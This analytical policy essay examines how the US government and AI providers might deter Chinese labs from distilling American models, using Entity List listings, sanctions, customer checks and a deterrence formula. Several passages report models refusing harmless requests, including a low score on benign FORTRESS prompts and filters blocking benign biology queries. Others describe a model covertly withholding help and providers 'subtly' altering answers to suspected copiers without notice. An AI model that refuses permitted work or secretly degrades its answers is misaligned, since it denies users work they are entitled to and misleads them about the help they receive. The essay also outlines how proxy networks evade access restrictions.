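The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to add. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the licence requirement covers everything subject to American export rules and officials refuse applications by default.

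The committee needs much less evidence than a claimant needs to win a lawsuit. It must have reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the public evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already appears to meet this standard.

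Listing would make it harder for these companies to buy advanced chips. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, and listing the companies would restore the presumption of refusal for them. Listing would not freeze their money or stop Americans from using their models. They could also keep renting chips in other countries or set up new companies, and some listed Chinese firms have created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department has a rule that extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

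Z.AI's case suggests that listing a company does not by itself stop extraction. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The September advisory alleges that by mid-2026 the company had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The listing may even have increased Z.AI's interest in American models' answers by making chips harder to get. Once Z.AI was on the list, the government could also no longer deter it by threatening to add it.

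The government has been reluctant to list the others. In June a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Distillation cannot have been the reason in every case, since one of the companies was CXMT, which makes memory chips. In mid-October Zhou wrote that the government had still not listed anyone for distillation.

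In late November the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the company that Anthropic accused of the largest campaign against Claude. It listed Apex, the data-centre company Megaspeed and five others because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. In the rule, the department does not accuse them of distillation or say that any diversion had happened. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will contest the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

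### Sanctions and duties on cloud companies

The president can go further under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security recommends building up to this in stages. After listing the three laboratories, the government would forbid American cloud companies to supply them with computing power for training, and sanction the proxy operators and the individual researchers and executives involved. It would block the laboratories themselves only if they still did not stop. At each stage, it would tell them the conditions for lifting the penalties, such as verifiable commitments to end their campaigns and dismantle their fake accounts.

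Acting early against proxy operators is a good idea because many copiers may depend on the same network, and its owners may have money or customers outside China. Early action would work less well against small resellers that take payment in yuan and can easily change their names. Prosecuting people in China would be even harder because the United States would first have to take them into custody.

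The government could also require cloud companies and resellers to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. The proposal covered rented computing power, so it could have exposed someone training a student model on an American cloud, but not someone who only bought a teacher model's answers. H.R. 8283 would not fill this gap, because it targets foreign sellers that knowingly give companies access to models that location rules bar them from using, and does not require American resellers to verify their customers' identities.

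Listing and sanctioning companies would indirectly require some checks, because cloud companies, aggregators and model platforms would have to avoid prohibited dealings with them. But comparing customers' names with a list would not catch a laboratory that buys through a proxy network. To catch it, each reseller would have to find out who finally receives the answers, which some providers already require by contract. A law could extend this duty to resellers whose providers don't require it, removing the advantage of being lax. It would also make every small reseller collect identity documents, so exempting customers who buy only small amounts would make sense.

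The Commerce Department has gone further with chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. This closes part of the gap left by the Entity List. The rule makes training more expensive for Chinese developers whether or not they distil American models, so it gives them no particular reason to stop copying.

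### Signs of an effect

The best public evidence that any of these efforts has slowed a Chinese developer is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two unnamed people said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were "partly" responsible for the delay. The same person said Z.AI had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

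The chip rule took effect more than halfway through November, so it probably explains little of the first delay, unless Z.AI's suppliers had cut it off in anticipation. The source attributes only the possible slip into 2027 to the rule. Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. That forecast is about chips, so it is not evidence that safeguards against distillation work.

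The evidence is weak even for the first delay, because it comes from one anonymous person who did not say how much of the delay the safeguards had caused. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's latest release, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. The company had also faced restrictions on buying American chips for almost two years. The person may well have been right, but American safeguards are a convenient excuse for a missed deadline. A delay also does not show that the finished model will be any worse.

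The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported the day before that the American government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. This makes it more plausible that developers are under some pressure, but doesn't establish what delayed GLM-5.5. It also fits Anthropic's claim that its new defences sharply cut the reasoning that copiers could collect.

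If the safeguards did delay Z.AI, the providers deserve most of the credit, since the government had only advised them. According to Zhou, David Sacks has suggested that such defences reduce the need for immediate government action. Supporters of sanctions reply that companies cannot punish the copiers they block, so copiers lose little by trying again.

### Costs and retaliation

Toner warned that measures aimed narrowly at distillation could harm American companies and divert effort. A government with limited staff may get more from helping providers protect their weights against hackers and insiders than from tracing fake accounts. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) supported strong action against China but told Congress that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI. Without that estimate, nobody can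 judge how much disruption from a penalty would be justified.

Full blocking sanctions would also disrupt American companies. They would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and could leave companies unsure whether they may keep using a Chinese model whose weights they downloaded legally. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off access to openly released Chinese models. Officials could reduce the harm by giving existing users time to switch, or by issuing a general licence for models already in use.

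China has promised countermeasures if the United States acts against its AI companies. It has little direct leverage over the American laboratories, because they sell so little there. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals a more serious danger, because China has used them before and the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. American penalties meant to protect models such as Claude or GPT could therefore harm American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

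## When a promise not to copy is credible

A government hesitates to impose a penalty that would also hurt its own manufacturers, and the companies it threatens know this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, because the maker then has to carry it out, while a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the maker then has to keep it. The recipient of either has to judge whether its maker will still want to act on it when the time comes.

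Schelling argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up some of their freedom, for instance by signing a contract that makes it expensive to back down. He counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's useful legal privileges, because few people will lend to a company they cannot take to court. A Chinese laboratory that sincerely wanted to buy Claude's answers for a permitted purpose would have this problem, because it could not easily give Anthropic a way to make it pay if it broke a promise not to train a rival model on those answers.

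### The deterrence condition

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treats breaking the law as a choice that depends on the expected gain, the chance of punishment and its severity. On the same reasoning, a user who cares only about money will keep a promise not to copy if

*p* × *e* × *S* + *C* ≥ *G*

*G* is the gain from copying. *C* is the cost of evading access restrictions, for example by buying accounts from a proxy network, and the copier pays it whether or not anyone notices. *S* is the size of the sanction, *p* is the chance that somebody detects and proves the copying, and *e* is the chance that somebody can then impose the sanction.

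Suppose, using invented figures, that *G* is $50 million, *S* is $200 million, *C* is $2 million and *p* is 0.5. If *e* is 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × $200 million + $2 million = $52 million, slightly more than *G*, so the promise is credible. If *e* is 0.05, the left side is $7 million, and a copier makes a net gain of $43 million on average.

Better detection would hardly help in the second case. Even if the provider could prove every act of copying, the left side would rise only to 12. For the promise to be credible, the sanction would have to be $1.92 billion. When *e* is 0.5, by contrast, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 10 to the left side.

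Heavy fines combined with rare detection work badly against copiers, although Becker's reasoning seems to favour them, because catching offenders costs money whereas a larger fine costs society little. A startup with $30 million cannot pay more than that, whatever its contract says, and a very large penalty does great harm if the accusation is false. Variant cites music piracy as a precedent, since the record companies won their lawsuits against Napster and Grokster but illicit file-sharing kept growing. Most people who shared files had little reason to expect a penalty themselves.

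The condition also requires the provider to guess *G*, and it leaves out attitudes to risk and the timing of sanctions. It uses averages, but a cautious board might reject a profitable plan because of a 1 in 40 chance of a ruinous penalty, while a founder whose company will fail without a better model might ignore the same risk. A sanction that arrives five years later deters less than one that arrives before the student model goes on sale.

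### Raising costs and punishing

Most of the measures against copying affect mainly one term of the condition.

| Term | Measures that change it |
|---|---|
| *G*, the gain | Hiding reasoning traces; altering answers |
| *C*, the cost of evasion | Identity checks; closing accounts quickly |
| *p*, detection and proof | Traffic monitoring; provenance signals; sharing clues; audits of training data |
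| *e*, the chance of imposing the sanction | Negotiated contracts; deposits; arbitration against companies with assets abroad |
| *S*, the sanction | Damages fixed in advance; loss of access; government penalties |

Measures that lower *G* or raise *C* do not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. A copier who cannot read the teacher's reasoning cannot use it, even if the provider would never sue. But these measures also burden honest customers, whereas a sanction falls only on the accused.

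Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way about Claude Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original explanation for secretly limiting the model's help with frontier AI development. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but according to the explanation, a technical safeguard "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic evidently expected those users to ignore the terms, so it tried to reduce what they could gain.

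A provider could also reduce *G* by selling licences to train on its answers. If a licence cost $20 million, a developer would save at most $20 million by copying instead of buying one. With the other figures unchanged, the promise would hold once *e* reached 0.18, rather than 0.48. But the provider would be helping a rival, which its terms are meant to prevent.

Just Security calls private defences "triage" because they leave copiers with a high expected benefit and almost no expected cost. This fairly describes the punishment so far, but it gives too little weight to *C* and *G*. If better safeguards raised the foreign copier's *C* from 2 to 15 and cut its *G* from 50 to 20, the two sides would be equal, even with *e* still at 0.05. There is some evidence that safeguards have an effect. The Business Times carried the report that they had helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, and a person familiar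 with Moonshot said they had slowed that company too (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Both accounts are anonymous, but if they are right, safeguards slowed both companies without either first being penalised for distillation.

Public accusations seem to have had less effect. In its June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June to Alibaba. ThePrint reported in September that Anthropic had raised this to more than 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. If Anthropic counted both in the same way, at least 122 million came after 5 June. Anthropic may instead have found more of the earlier traffic, but nothing in the figures suggests that the accusation made Alibaba stop.

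### When a provider will carry out its threat

Closing a copier's account loses revenue, though probably not enough to matter to a large provider. At the 4.5 cents per exchange assumed earlier, 151 million exchanges would bring in about $6.8 million. Mistakes are a more serious deterrent to enforcement, because they drive away honest customers and the people who hear their complaints. If a share *q* of flagged accounts belongs to copiers, closing all of them is worthwhile when

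*q* × *B* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *L*

The provider gains *B* from closing a copier's account and loses *L* from closing an honest one. In the earlier example, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged about 105 honest accounts for every copier. If *L* is $500, *B* has to be about $52,600 for the provider to break even on closing flagged accounts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, *B* has to be only $526.

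Just Security notes that proxy networks replaced banned accounts within hours, so *B* may be small. Copiers can therefore expect the provider to act only if its evidence is strong. A more accurate detector makes the provider's threat more believable, while tougher wording in the terms adds little to its credibility.

Enforcing the promise against a large customer can also be expensive. Suppose a software company spends $20 million a year on Claude and trains a small coding model on the answers, and Anthropic can prove it. Ending the contract would lose Anthropic that revenue and probably send the customer to OpenAI, and the small model would still exist. Anthropic would be tempted to settle for a warning. It would have more reason to act if other customers were watching, since they would learn from a warning that copying carries little penalty.

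Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into smaller ones, so that each is small enough to carry out and doing so makes the next more believable. A provider could first withdraw reasoning summaries, then access to its newest model, and finally the account. The customer can stop copying at each stage, and the provider never has to give up $20 million at once.

Anthropic has shown that it will accept many false alarms when it thinks the danger is serious. Thinking Machines Lab compared models on FORTRESS, a test that includes harmless requests resembling dangerous ones about weapons and violence. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.1% on the harmless requests, against 98.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Accepting false alarms shows resolve because they annoy customers, but Anthropic might not annoy as many customers to protect its models from copying as it does to prevent violence.

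A provider can also avoid much of this problem by choosing its customers more carefully. Variant expects American laboratories to restrict public access to their latest models and sell mainly to businesses. This would leave them with fewer anonymous accounts to police and more customers who have something to lose by breaking a promise not to copy. However, individuals and small firms would lose access to the best models.

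### Rules, automatic responses and audits

A provider can make its threats more believable by publishing what it will do. It might announce that it will close any account it links to a proxy network within 48 hours, however much the customer spends. Making an exception for a large customer would then break a public promise. The provider also becomes less free to make reasonable exceptions, such as forgiving a university group that shared a login by mistake. It would do better to publish the penalty and the standard of proof but keep the detector's thresholds secret, because copiers who knew them could stay just below them.

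Automatic responses remove the temptation to back down. Anthropic's check on edited conversations, for example, takes effect without an employee deciding, so a large customer has nobody to bargain with at that moment. But a customer also cannot explain itself to an automatic system, so automation suits responses that do little harm when they are wrong.

Outsiders still need to know whether the provider follows its rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including distillation, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are its most notable cases, not typical misuse, so a copier who reads the report cannot tell what share of campaigns Anthropic stops.

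An outside auditor could examine a random sample of alarms and report how many led to action, how quickly, and whether large customers were treated more leniently. The auditor would need access to some customers' prompts and to the provider's detection methods, either of which could leak. Evidence that the provider rarely acts might also weaken the threat of enforcement, which gives the provider a reason to avoid an audit even though everyone else has reason to want that information.

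A developer can make its promise more credible by letting an independent auditor check its training data, with the kinds of proof described earlier, which raises *p*. Companies that plan to copy have more reason to refuse an audit, so agreeing to one is evidence that a company is honest. Refusing is weaker evidence that a company plans to copy, because an honest company may want to protect its methods.

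### What providers promise their users

The deterrence condition also applies to providers. A provider that promises never to secretly worsen its answers could gain by breaking the promise, because hidden changes waste a copier's time and money. Users have little chance of noticing, so *p* is low. They learned of Fable 5's hidden safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card.

A provider that breaks its promise mainly risks losing its customers' trust. Goldman notes that Anthropic had already faced complaints earlier in the year over unannounced changes to Claude Code that developers said made it worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since advised companies to alter suspected copiers' answers "subtly". This gives providers a reason to break a promise to make all their interventions visible, because they cannot both follow the advice and keep the promise.

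A notice is useful only if it reaches the person or program relying on the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a log entry separate from the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. A careless tester could credit Fable with Opus's work, or mistake a blocked API request for the model being unable to do the task.

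Users can at least complain about interventions they can see. Security researchers objected to Fable's filters within days of its release. Variant reports that Anthropic later admitted the filters had caught "almost certainly benign" requests, and that in August it cut biology-related switches by about 85%.

A promise to hear appeals is more believable if the provider sets a deadline, assigns someone who did not make the original decision, and publishes how many decisions it reverses. Appeals also help separate honest customers from copiers, since someone using an invented identity would have to forge documents that a real business can easily produce. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so in an appeal over older exchanges, the customer may have the only copy.

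Researchers need a firmer promise of access, because a provider could withdraw it after an unflattering result. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period and let the provider end it early only if an independent person confirms a breach. In return, researchers could accept volume limits and audits. They would also risk their careers if they copied the model.

### Copying at second hand

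A promise not to copy binds only the person who makes it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their customers' conversations through Claude, and those customers had promised Anthropic nothing. According to ThePrint, Anthropic alleged that some of the conversations contained sensitive information and that both companies trained on Claude's answers. The arrangement would also have given the companies a supply of realistic prompts.

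Answers can leak from honest accounts too. Variant describes services that give customers access to Claude and keep the conversations, and browser plug-ins that could let users sell their own. Each user might earn only a few dollars, but a provider is very unlikely to pursue one person over a few hundred answers. A buyer could then assemble a large collection without opening any accounts.

Copiers can also switch to another provider's model. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Suppose that copying one provider's model would gain the copier $50 million but cost $30 million in evasion, while copying another's would gain $45 million and cost $3 million. Ignoring sanctions, the copier would net $20 million from the first and $42 million from the second. If evading the first provider's defences used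 to cost $2 million, the copier could previously have netted $48 million. The stronger defences protect the first provider, but they reduce the copier's best available profit by only $6 million.

Training on an open model that somebody else distilled is the hardest leak to stop. Variant gives Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as an example of an American developer distilling an open Chinese model. The company confirms this but describes a limited role for the distillation. It trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with answers generated by open models "including Kimi K2.5". This step used a small fraction of the computing, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

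The American agencies allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o's answers to train Kimi K2. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) states that Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. If the allegation is true, GPT-4o's answers could have influenced Inkling through K2 and K2.5. Nobody has shown how much they did, and the small share of computing does not settle the question. Fable's answers cannot have reached Inkling through K2.5, however, because Moonshot published K2.5 months before Anthropic released Fable.

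Inkling is also evidence that copying a model does not necessarily spread poor safeguards. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, it scored 78.0% on FORTRESS's harmful requests, compared with 54.1% for K2.5, one of its teacher models. Inkling was safer on this measure, presumably because its developer did its own safety training.

Thinking Machines Lab could use K2.5 without breaking any promise to OpenAI. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company released Inkling in July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others build on that model too. Punishing the first copier cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so deterrence can prevent this kind of spread only if it works before the first student model becomes public.

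### A domestic company, a reseller and a foreign laboratory

The table applies the condition to five invented situations, with amounts in millions of dollars. Resellers promise to check their customers, so for them *G* is the profit from serving copiers.

| Who makes the promise | *p* | *e* | *S* | *C* | Left side | *G* | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company, standard terms | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 20 | 50 | No |
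| Domestic company, negotiated contract with audit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Established reseller | 0.4 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 7.2 | 3 | Yes |
| Proxy network | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Foreign laboratory | 0.5 | 0.05 | 200 | 2 | 7 | 50 | No |

A domestic company can be sued, but that is not enough if the courts refuse to enforce the ban on training rival models. Elon Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models suggests that American companies do not always see such bans as a serious obstacle. A negotiated contract can raise both *p* and *e*. The company may also fear losing the provider's services, particularly if its engineers depend on them every day.

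A provider can punish a reseller without a court by cutting off its supply. This is a serious threat to an established reseller with honest customers, but not to a proxy network that can reopen under another name. The threat also fails if the provider depends too heavily on the reseller. If a cloud platform brings in a large part of the provider's sales, *e* might be only 0.1. The left side for the established reseller would then fall to 0.8, and the reseller would no longer profit from checking its customers.

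Contract damages do little to deter a foreign laboratory that the courts cannot reach. A proposal by Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in Just Security, would make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in breach of the provider's terms. That would increase *S* for everyone, but it would change little for people the United States cannot arrest. The threat of closing accounts is also weak against Chinese laboratories, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to them, so they have no legitimate access to lose.

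Such a laboratory could make its promise credible by depositing money with a neutral agent outside China. If *p* is 0.5 and the agent would hand over the money in 90% of proven cases, the deposit would have to be about $111 million to outweigh a $50 million gain. Alibaba could probably afford that, but a smaller laboratory might not be able to. Neither has a reason to offer a deposit as long as Anthropic will not sell to them and proxy networks will.
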